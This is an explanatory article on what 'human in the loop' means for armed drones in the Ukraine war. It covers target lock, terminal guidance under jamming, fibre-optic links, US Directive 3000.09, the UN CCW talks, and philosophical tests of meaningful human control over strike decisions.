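# Human-in-the-loop control of lethal drones: what the term requires and whether it holds in battle

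## What "human in the loop" means for an armed drone

"Human in the loop" describes a machine that cannot finish a task until a person acts. A human-in-the-loop weapon cannot attack a target until a person approves that attack. The phrase comes from control engineering and is now used wherever software helps make decisions, including in hospitals, banks and armies. Armed forces and drone makers use it as an assurance that a person makes the final decision to kill.

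Most of the evidence on how this works in combat comes from the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Drones now cause a large share of the deaths there. By June 2026 Ukrainian forces had struck more than 800,000 targets with drones since January, and drones accounted for over 90 per cent of all hits, according to Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (*Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones*, 2026). These figures come from one side in the war. The main type of drone used is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft, often carrying explosives, that a pilot flies using video from its camera.

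An "unmanned" vehicle has nobody on board, but a person may still control it. President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that in a comparable operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

### One attack, step by step

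An attack follows a strike sequence: find the target, identify it, track it, decide whether to strike, approach, hit, and assess the result. For example, a Ukrainian crew might use one FPV drone to attack a supply truck behind the Russian line.

Before a drone can strike a truck, someone has to find it. Commanders follow enemy movements on command-post screens, using video from reconnaissance and FPV drones, according to Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Software also helps. The Ukrainian platform Griselda processes intercepted Russian communications, and its founder claims that it replaces 99 per cent of the human work of transcribing and interpreting them.

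The next step is to identify the object, for example as a Russian truck. Traditionally the crew does this by eye. Automatic target recognition software picks out and labels people, vehicles or aircraft in sensor images. The Decoder, summarising a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, says the software's average range in combat has risen from 300 metres to one kilometre, and is two kilometres in ideal conditions. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, says the software compares the camera's picture with examples that people have loaded beforehand and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. A label of "truck" therefore does not show who is in the truck or what it carries.

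The truck is moving, so the crew has to track it. The pilot can do this by eye, or mark the truck on the screen and have software pursue it. The moment the software takes over is known as target lock. The most widely used Ukrainian system can follow vehicles at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

The next step is deciding whether to strike. Ukraine's official position is that a person must make this decision, and the law of war requires more of that person than simply approving the strike. Campaigners and diplomats use the term "meaningful human control" for the demand that a person's part in a strike be informed, effective and accountable.

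The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone steers it all the way to the target. The enemy tries to prevent this by jamming, which is radio interference that cuts the control and video link between pilot and drone, or blocks satellite navigation. The usual software remedy is terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself from target lock to impact. In 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, tested it with seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The pilots had to take their hands off the remote control during the attack. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven manufacturers passed, according to *Ministry of Defense and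 Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report on the news site Censor.NET. The trial tested steering reasonably well, but it used one known kind of target and the pass mark was based on hits, so it shows little about whether the drones can tell one vehicle from another.

Whether the drone hits or misses, its camera is usually lost, so another drone overhead typically films the result for someone to assess. Fedorov said Ukraine made 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025 and that drone video confirmed every one, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026).

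Software can now contribute to nearly every step, though usually through separate products. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance, image recognition and target locking as distinct tasks, each narrow enough to run on little processing power. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that deployed systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. With target lock, however, a single button press may end the tracking, express the decision and start the approach.

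### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify the weapons by how much control a person has over their attacks. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon may attack by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person's approval or supervision.

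Some weapons do not fit neatly into these categories. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, gives a pistol as its example of a human in the loop, because it cannot fire unless someone pulls the trigger. The entry classes a self-aiming rifle, for which a person selects the target and the weapon picks the moment to fire, as on the loop. But the rifle will not work without that selection, so it ought to count as in the loop. An FPV drone with target lock has much the same design, since a person must mark the target but does not have to do anything afterwards. Its maker can truthfully say that a human is in the loop, though a critic can fairly object that this was true only until the drone was 500 metres from its target.

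The other boundary of the middle category, human on the loop, is also unclear. Suppose a commander can switch on and off a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. *Warfare* argues that the switch does not put a human on the loop, because the gun both selects and engages its targets, but concedes that the difference is one of degree. The switch is also a weak form of supervision if nobody can reach it in time, and *Warfare* observes that people are far less able than such weapons to monitor and react.

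People send some drones to an area rather than at a specific target. The Hornet is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can search for a target before it attacks. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. By the definitions above, a Hornet used this way has a human out of the loop, unless somebody is watching and can call it off. Yet people chose the area and the moment of launch, and they trained the software on footage of Russian equipment. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone similarly selected what to bomb but relied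 on a map that a person had drawn. One specialist who spoke to UNN argued that the operator is still necessary, citing an arrangement in which the operator guides the drone to the target area and the drone searches for and identifies targets by itself if contact fails.

The Hornet also does not fit well with the CSIS finding that deployed systems do not "typically" run the whole process. The most likely explanation is that the technology has advanced, since the procurement figures in the CSIS report are from 2024 and the Hornet reports are from 2026. The Hornet could also be an exception, which the word "typically" allows for.

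### Where the loop comes from

In control engineering, a loop is a repeating cycle in which a sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with the desired value, and an actuator makes a change that affects the next reading. A thermostat and a boiler form such a loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors as perhaps one of the earliest to show a loop with a person in it. The diagram extends a machine's own circuit of sensing and acting to include a human who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine from a distance.

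An FPV pilot fits that drawing almost perfectly. The camera sends a picture, the pilot moves the sticks, the motors respond, the aircraft shifts, and the picture changes. Jamming breaks this loop. If the drone has no guidance software, jamming usually ends the attack too, because the aircraft goes off course. Terminal guidance restores the loop without the pilot by connecting the camera to an onboard processor that controls the motors.

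The human therefore leaves the loop at target lock in the engineer's sense, but is still in it in the sense defence ministries use, because a person approved the strike. The two senses are compatible because the first concerns flight control and the second concerns the decision to strike.

Wilson and colleagues think the word "loop" does harm when it is applied to decisions. A loop returns to where it began, but the information for a decision comes from many places, and the outcome does not routinely flow back to each of them. Describing a human as "in the loop" of a decision therefore leaves out what the person saw, what they could have changed and whether they changed anything. The paper's title, "humanwashing", is modelled on "greenwashing" and means misusing such language to make a system look good.

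A strike does have a return path, since video of the result goes back to the command post and a miss may bring a second drone. But that information arrives after the explosion, so it can only improve the next attack. The paper is about decision software in general, with weapons only in the background, and it has no evidence about drone crews. Its point about language still applies to them because the ambiguity is in the phrase "human in the loop" itself.

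In everyday speech, someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants news and does not expect to act on it. Wilson and colleagues distinguish this information loop from a control loop, whose purpose is to act. An officer who watches a strike on a screen but cannot call it off is only in the information loop.

### Chose, approved, can stop

Officials and companies use "human in the loop" to promise at least three different things: that a person chose the target, that a person approved this particular attack, and that a person can still stop it. All three are true of a hand-flown drone with a good link, which may be why people rarely distinguish them. With other arrangements, only some of them are true.

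| Arrangement | A person chose the target | A person approved this attack | A person can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies the drone by hand to impact | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the link holds |
| Pilot locks the target, software flies the rest, link intact | Yes | Yes | Only if the controls include a way to abort |
| Pilot locks the target, software flies the rest, link jammed | Yes | Yes | No |
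| Software proposes a target, a person accepts it | Partly | Yes | Depends on the link and the controls |
| People pick an area, software picks targets inside it | No, only the area | No, only the launch | Depends on the link and the controls |
| Sentry gun with an off switch | No | No | Yes, if someone reacts in time |

The row with the jammed link deserves the most attention because jamming is a main reason for fitting terminal guidance. The software is therefore most useful when nobody can call the drone back. How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies alone. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would cover the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Not much changes on most roads in that time, although a civilian car can come round a bend.

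Public statements seldom specify which decisions a human makes. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, on drones that intercept Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones, describes terminal guidance as a human selecting the target and authorizing the engagement while the system handles the interception. That covers choosing the target and approving the attack, but not stopping it. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence promised human approval when it wrote of its trial that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". In the English version on Censor.NET, the human makes the decision "to use it", where "it" could equally mean the AI or the strike. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), a Russian-language report on the same trial, describes soldiers deciding whether to use the guidance function on a given mission, which is a different decision from approving an attack.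 Some of these differences surely come from loose translation, but readers cannot tell from the press coverage alone which decision the ministry guarantees a human will make.

### How common each kind is

In the New York Times Magazine's account of the war in 2025, drones under full human control far outnumbered semi-autonomous ones. Nobody seems to have published a proper count for 2026, so the picture below is rough and based on partial figures.

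In 2024 the Ukrainian armed forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about one in 200 of the roughly two million drones the country produced that year. The share has since grown. AI targeting spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a publication on the war. The defence ministry reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but neither its statement nor the coverage of the trial includes a starting number, so the number of such strikes could still be small.

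Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, or over 3,000 a month, most with AI guidance and targeting, a defence source told Janes (2026) in September. Ukrainian forces claimed to have struck 181,000 targets in May. As a rough estimate, Hornets would account for about 2 per cent of strikes at the May rate, even if every one had hit a target.

Total production is uncertain too. Firsov expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026. Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026), which retells an article in The Times, describes a plan for seven million drones of all types, more than 65 per cent of them FPV drones, or over 4.5 million. Neither total separates drones with guidance software from those without it.

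Some crews avoid jamming without AI by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it unreels as it flies. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's use such cables, though these figures need confirmation from another source. If they are roughly right, a large minority of drones keep a jam-proof link to a pilot.

*The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), a market study from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, judged in March that military AI in Ukraine was "still mainly human-in-the-loop". That fits the numbers, but it could also be true if a great many drones need a person to mark the target and cannot receive further commands from that person afterward.

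## What a valid human strike decision requires

A soldier who approves a strike without looking at the screen is a human in the loop, but has hardly made a decision. The law of war, military policies and a philosophical account of control all bear on what else a decision requires. They largely overlap but differ on whether a person must approve every strike.

### What the law of war asks someone to judge

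Existing law covers autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, and it applies equally to hand-flown drones. The main duties are distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (avoiding excessive civilian harm) and precaution (taking feasible care). The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in the most detail. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic duties as binding.

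Distinction can require more than recognising what something is. Under the Protocol, an object is a military target if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A Russian army truck on a supply road meets the first condition by its nature, so recognising it is nearly enough. A bakery van meets it only if, say, it is carrying ammunition, which nobody can tell from its outline. People are harder to classify, because a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target but still wears the same uniform. An attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one.

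Proportionality requires someone to estimate the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the strike would cause, estimate the concrete and direct military advantage, and refrain if the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Striking a truck may be lawful on an empty road and unlawful ten minutes later, when the truck is beside a queue for water. The military advantage of destroying it depends on its load and on the commander's plans for that day, neither of which the drone's video shows. In the *Galić* case, over the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

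Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down. It also means cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to apply during terminal guidance under jamming, when the crew can neither see a change nor act on it. Lawyers do not generally treat the duty as a ban on weapons that cannot be recalled, since artillery shells cannot be recalled either. But it gives the crew good reason to check the road carefully before target lock, because they may not be able to see it again.

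### Must a person approve each attack?

No treaty explicitly requires a person to approve each attack. On one reading, the Protocol implies this requirement because it places the duties to verify, weigh and refrain on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, and the facts they must weigh concern a particular place and time. Someone who launches a weapon that picks its own target may not know what it will hit, or when or where, and so, on this reading, cannot have made the judgement the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war worldwide, leans towards this view. It has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

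The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* starts from the same premise, that the duties bind people and not weapons, but draws the opposite conclusion. The commander, rather than the weapon, must judge proportionality, and can do so before launch using what is known about the area, the time and the weapon's behaviour. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which leaves room to treat an hour's operation with several strikes as one attack based on one decision. For decades, navies have laid sea mines and used automatic guns against incoming missiles on much this basis. A supporter of the first reading can reply that mines are a poor precedent, since states wrote special rules for them because they explode regardless of who sets them off.

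The disagreement is about how much a person can foresee. A commander who activates a weapon for ten minutes over a trench line, with no civilians for kilometres around, can foresee nearly as much as a pilot watching the video. A commander who activates it for a weekend over a region with inhabited villages is mostly guessing. The American reading fits the text better, because the drafters could have required approval of each strike and did not. But there is a stronger practical case for the stricter reading whenever the area is large or people live in it.

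Even the ICRC does not ask for a person to approve every strike. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans, with restrictions on the rest. A predictable weapon that picks out tanks by itself could presumably be allowed under those rules. Human approval is also not enough to make a strike decision valid, because a pilot who approves a strike without making a feasible check of the target breaches the duty of precaution even though a human is in the loop.

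### Directive 3000.09 is not a human-in-the-loop rule

The best-known military policy on the subject is the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its central sentence requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

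Many people have read Defense Department policy as requiring a human in the loop. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said he thought current policy required a human in the decision-making process for any lethal effect on a person, and a news outlet reported that as official policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that it is not, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Defense Department policy. The paper predates the 2023 update, which did not add such a requirement.

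The directive's text supports CSIS's account. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and sets out how to get one approved. Three senior officials must agree before formal development and three before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that it will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

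The policy includes a procedure for approving such weapons, so it does not forbid them. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

A US government paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. That flexibility is sensible for a ship under missile attack, but it also means that nobody can tell from the word alone whether a drone crew must see the target.

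The directive's closest category to a human in the loop is semi-autonomous weapons, which should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The Congressional Research Service equates this category with "human in the loop", but the match is not exact. A target group can be a particular formation of tanks, though not a model of tank, so one selection may cover several strikes. The category also includes some fire-and-forget missiles that lock on after launch. With these, the crew rely on tactics to make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets they chose.

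The US directive does not bind Ukraine, but its definitions help classify the kinds of weapon used there. The classifications below are inferences from the directive's text, not Pentagon rulings.

| Weapon and use | Class under the directive | Human's place | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand to impact | Probably outside the directive, which exempts manually guided munitions | In the loop | No |
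| FPV drone with target lock and terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | In the loop | No |
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship from missiles | Autonomous, operator-supervised | On the loop | No |
| Hornet sent to an area to find and attack vehicles, with nobody watching | Autonomous | Out of the loop | Yes, unless waived |

The second row matters most for the drones described so far. The Department of Defense lists terminal guidance onto a selected target among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may have. An American FPV drone that nobody could call off after target lock would therefore need no senior review. It would still have to meet the general design rules, which require controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

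The 2023 update also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, with annual reviews afterwards, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The order says little about what the update should contain, beyond a wish for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use. Just Security, a site on law and national security, argued in July that the definitions need tightening rather than replacing, partly because people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised".

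The revised US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without publishing it, is a better guide to where policy is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg, which reviewed the document. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

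Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns the future, while the official was describing the present. But "critical" is vague, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop for every such decision.

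### The UN talks

Diplomats have discussed an international standard for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has drafted elements of possible rules, centered on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase reads like a compromise between American officials, who have long preferred "judgment", and most supporters of a treaty, who want "control". "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate" in the American directive.

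The phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. The talks concern weapons with a human on or out of the loop. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the November conference said the next phase would help determine which of them to ban and which to permit under regulation, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Any of these weapons that states permit will, by definition, attack targets that nobody has individually approved. In a report they adopted by consensus in 2023, the experts relied on other safeguards, writing that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation, and train the operators.

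The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations. But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. They settled for a two-year mandate under which the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

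The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity. It urged governments to act on an October 2026 resolution in which 163 states at the UN General Assembly's First Committee called for negotiations on an instrument.

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week. In earlier papers to the expert group, Russia argued that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

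China's position is less clear. Khaama Press and The News both name the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, but neither mentions China. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features, including lethality, a lack of human control throughout the task, and no way to terminate the attack. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover few, if any, weapons that armies want.

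Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), relaying The Guardian. Supporting a protocol and being open to one are quite different commitments, so this is weak evidence of which rules Ukraine would accept. Ukraine's position is still notable because its forces already use drones that such a protocol might restrict.

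### Tracking and tracing

None of this wording explains what control consists of. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers an answer that builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control what they do when their actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

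Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If something happens that ought to stop the strike, the system's behaviour should change. The tracing condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood both what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for it.

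Suppose a well-trained pilot checks the road and locks onto a supply truck. Jamming then cuts the link, and in the last ten seconds a civilian bus stops alongside the truck. The pilot would have called off the strike, but the drone continues its attack. The strike meets the tracing condition because it can be traced to a pilot who understood the software and accepted the risk, but it fails the tracking condition because the bus's arrival did not change what the drone did.

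The reverse is possible too. A drone might detect the bus and turn away even though its crew has had ten minutes' instruction and nobody in the army knows when the software will do this. The drone would have responded to the right reason, but if it later hit a bus, nobody would have understood it well enough to answer for the result.

Neither condition requires a person in the loop, so a weapon with nobody in the loop could in principle meet both. Having a person in the loop is also not enough for full control, since the pilot in the first case was in the loop and control was still incomplete. It can be unclear whose reasons count when the pilot wants to spare the bus and the commander wants the truck destroyed almost regardless of the consequences. The law of war partly resolves this by ruling out some of the commander's reasons.

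Artillery poses another difficulty, because an ordinary shell cannot respond to reasons once fired, yet armies and lawyers accept its use. The best reply is that tracking is a matter of degree, since it applies to the whole arrangement, including the observer, the crew and the flight time. A few seconds of unresponsive flight towards a truck on an empty road reduces control only slightly, while several minutes over a town reduces it a lot.

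### Six tests

Law, policy and theory together suggest six tests of a strike decision, although no single document lists them. They apply to whatever the person actually decided, whether that was one strike or, as some propose, the limits within which software may choose. A strike that fails one test may still be lawful, but the claim that a person decided on it is weaker.

1. Enough information. The person knows what the target is, what is around it and why it is worth destroying. Distinction and proportionality both depend on this, and the Department of Defense requires controls that let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions". The dispute is over whether it is enough to know the area and the type of target, or whether somebody has to have seen this particular truck.

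2. Enough time. The person can look, think and change their mind before the chance to decide has gone. This test has the weakest support in the texts. Neither the Protocol nor the directive gives a number of seconds, and the law requires only feasible checks, which may be few when the crew are themselves under attack. The test follows from the first one, since information is useless to someone with no time to take it in. The American targeting doctrine's argument about the speed of war pulls the other way.

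3. Understanding of the system. The person knows what the software does, when it tends to fail, and what it will do if it loses the target or the link. They do not need to know how a neural network works. The directive requires the US armed services to certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities, and the tracing condition fails without someone who understands them. On paper, this is the least controversial of the six.

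4. Authority to refuse. The person can say no, and the strike then does not happen. The Protocol requires those who decide on an attack to refrain if the civilian harm would be excessive, which is an empty duty for anyone who has no power to refrain. The open question is who needs this authority. The directive refers to "commanders and operators" together, and does not settle whether a pilot must have a veto or whether the commander's is enough.

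5. Power to cancel up to a stated point. The crew can call off the strike until a moment that they know in advance. The Protocol's duty to cancel supports this, as do the directive's rules on switching functions off and on stopping attacks that stray outside the intended time or area. It is also the most disputed test, because shells, fire-and-forget missiles and jammed drones all pass a point of no return and the law tolerates them. The words "up to a stated point" are a way around that dispute, and neither the Protocol nor the directive contains them. For a jammed drone with terminal guidance, that point may be target lock.

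6. Traceable responsibility. Someone can follow the strike back to a named person who understood what they were approving. This is the tracing condition with a record attached. CCW member states adopted guiding principles in 2019 under which humans keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Russia and the United States both joined that consensus. It leaves open who should answer for an error to which a pilot, a commander and a software company have each contributed.

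## Jamming and the handover of the final approach to software

A crew can call off a strike only if its command reaches the drone, and close to the front it often does not. An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands and the other carrying video back. The pilot loses control of the drone if the first fails and cannot see where it is going if the second does. Crews can replace the radio with a cable, use a radio that resists interference better, or let software finish the attack. These remedies leave the pilot with very different amounts of control.

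### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer near the target can overpower a distant pilot's signal because radio signals weaken as they spread out. At twice the distance, a signal has a quarter of the strength. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a truck that carries a jammer. If the pilot and the jammer transmit with the same power, the jammer's noise reaches the drone about 400 times stronger than the pilot's commands, because the jammer is 20 times closer. The imbalance grows as the drone approaches the truck. In an earlier report by Janes, Oleksandr Bornyakov, then Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, said that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, which is the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work.

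Terrain can also cut the link. The signals travel in roughly straight lines, so hills, woods and buildings block them, and a drone that has a clear path to its pilot from high up may lose it when descending to attack. Even over flat ground, the Earth's curvature blocks the signal at low altitude. If the pilot's aerial is two metres up, a drone 25 kilometres away drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 20 metres, and trees usually break the link before that. Crews can relay the signal through a second drone, but jammers can attack that link too.

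Neither army seems to publish how often its drone links fail. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, wrote *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) for the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre on the law of war. He says jamming "routinely severs the operator's link" in a belt that a Ukrainian commander puts at roughly 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front, but he gives no rate.

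Ukrainian Armor and Fourth Law say that their guidance module, the TFL-1, makes strikes two to four times more effective, according to *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, a report on Censor.NET. If "effective" means hits per drone launched, a fourfold gain is possible only if no more than a quarter of the drones hit without the module, and a doubling only if no more than half did. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and some of the gain would come from steadier aim rather than from continuing the attack after the link is lost. Still, the claim would make little sense if most drones hit without the module.

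### What a cable or a better radio preserves

A fibre-optic drone receives commands and sends video through a glass cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, as Fakti.bg's *Financial Times.: Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive* explains. Hills and the horizon also interfere with the connection much less. The pilot sees the target until the camera breaks and can swerve away in the last second. If the cable snags or snaps, the attack normally fails. While it holds, no other remedy gives a person as much control over a drone in a jammed area.

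Both armies first used fibre-optic drones in late 2023, and by 2025 one could find and destroy a tank up to 40 kilometres from its operator, according to Digi24's *O componentă esențială folosită pe frontul din Ucraina și-a dublat prețul*, which retells a Kyiv Post article. Former defence minister Denys Shmyhal said in EMPR.media's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage* that Ukraine was sending more than 50,000 a month to the front before cable ran short. Russia was making more than 50,000 a month in 2025, according to Obozrevatel's *Россия наращивает производство дронов на оптоволокне*, which cites the Institute for the Study of War and, through it, the head of a Russian drone centre.

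Ukraine's figure comes to about 600,000 a year. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* puts Ukraine's minimum planned output at three million FPV drones, and 600,000 is 20 per cent of that. It is only about 7 per cent of the eight to nine million that Firsov expects for 2026. StrategyPage's estimate that 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones use a cable therefore looks too high, unless supply has grown greatly since Shmyhal spoke.

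Growth on that scale would be surprising, because fibre has become expensive. During 2026 the price of a kilometre of suitable fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30, partly because builders of AI data centres want the same material. Cable for a 30-kilometre flight now costs nearly $1,000. Analysts at the Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities estimate that drone makers could need 146 million kilometres in 2026, about two and a half times the previous year's demand. Russia buys centrally and in bulk, while hundreds of Ukrainian companies and intermediaries buy separately. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers are even putting cable on cheaper drones, such as the Molniya-2, to strike at longer range.

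Yaroslav Azhniuk, the head of Fourth Law, says the shortage of fibre-optic cable is pushing Ukrainian manufacturers and military units towards autonomous guidance. He sells autonomous guidance, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. The Financial Times' reporting, as relayed by UA.News, supports only part of his account. Some makers are giving up cable, but they are turning to wireless control and to Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300 each and keep a pilot connected. If Azhniuk is right that others are switching to autonomous guidance, some crews are losing the ability to cancel a strike because optical fibre is expensive.

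Better radios keep the pilot in control for longer, but nobody can be sure how much longer. One approach is to change frequency to escape the jamming. RBC-Ukraine reports that at a recent online demonstration organised by Brave1, manufacturers showed modular FPV drones with interchangeable frequencies, which crews can adapt to their part of the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* describes trials with eight manufacturers, in which drones flew missions of up to 25 kilometres and attacked targets under several kinds of jamming. Only some of the models completed the full cycle. The Russians will adapt their jammers to whatever works, so a link that survives jamming now may soon fail.

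### A target lock with Underdog

Terminal guidance is for attacks in which the link fails. One widely used module is Underdog, from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. C.J. Chivers described it in the New York Times Magazine after 18 months of reporting, and the drone news site DroneXL summarises his account.

The pilot flies the drone by hand, using the video, until the target comes into view, and then marks the target in a window on the screen. The pilot approves the attack and hands the steering to the software with that one mark. Chivers calls this process "pixel lock", which is a good description because the software follows a patch of the picture and has no information about why the pilot chose it.

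A pilot who sees something wrong during the pursuit can take back control if the radio link survives and the controls allow it. Another Ukrainian maker, X-Drone, lets remote pilots abort attacks that its software has begun, according to DroneXL. Once the link is lost, nobody can stop the drone. On some interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air, the software steers but the pilot can set off the explosive by hand, Delo.ua's *Дроны начинают сбивать "Шахеды" почти самостоятельно* (2026) reports. That arrangement would preserve a veto. A drone that exploded only on command would do far less damage after losing its link, but it would also be nearly useless against a target protected by jamming, so armies are unlikely to want it for attacks on trucks.

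Company statements can obscure this point. In August 2026 NORDA and the American firm Palladyne AI announced that they would combine Underdog with software that coordinates several drones. They promised "human-on-the-loop oversight" of engagement decisions throughout the mission. They also advertised that Underdog pursues its target even when jamming has disrupted communications with the aircraft. A person cannot supervise a drone that they can neither see through nor command, so the companies cannot keep their promise during the last part of a jammed attack.

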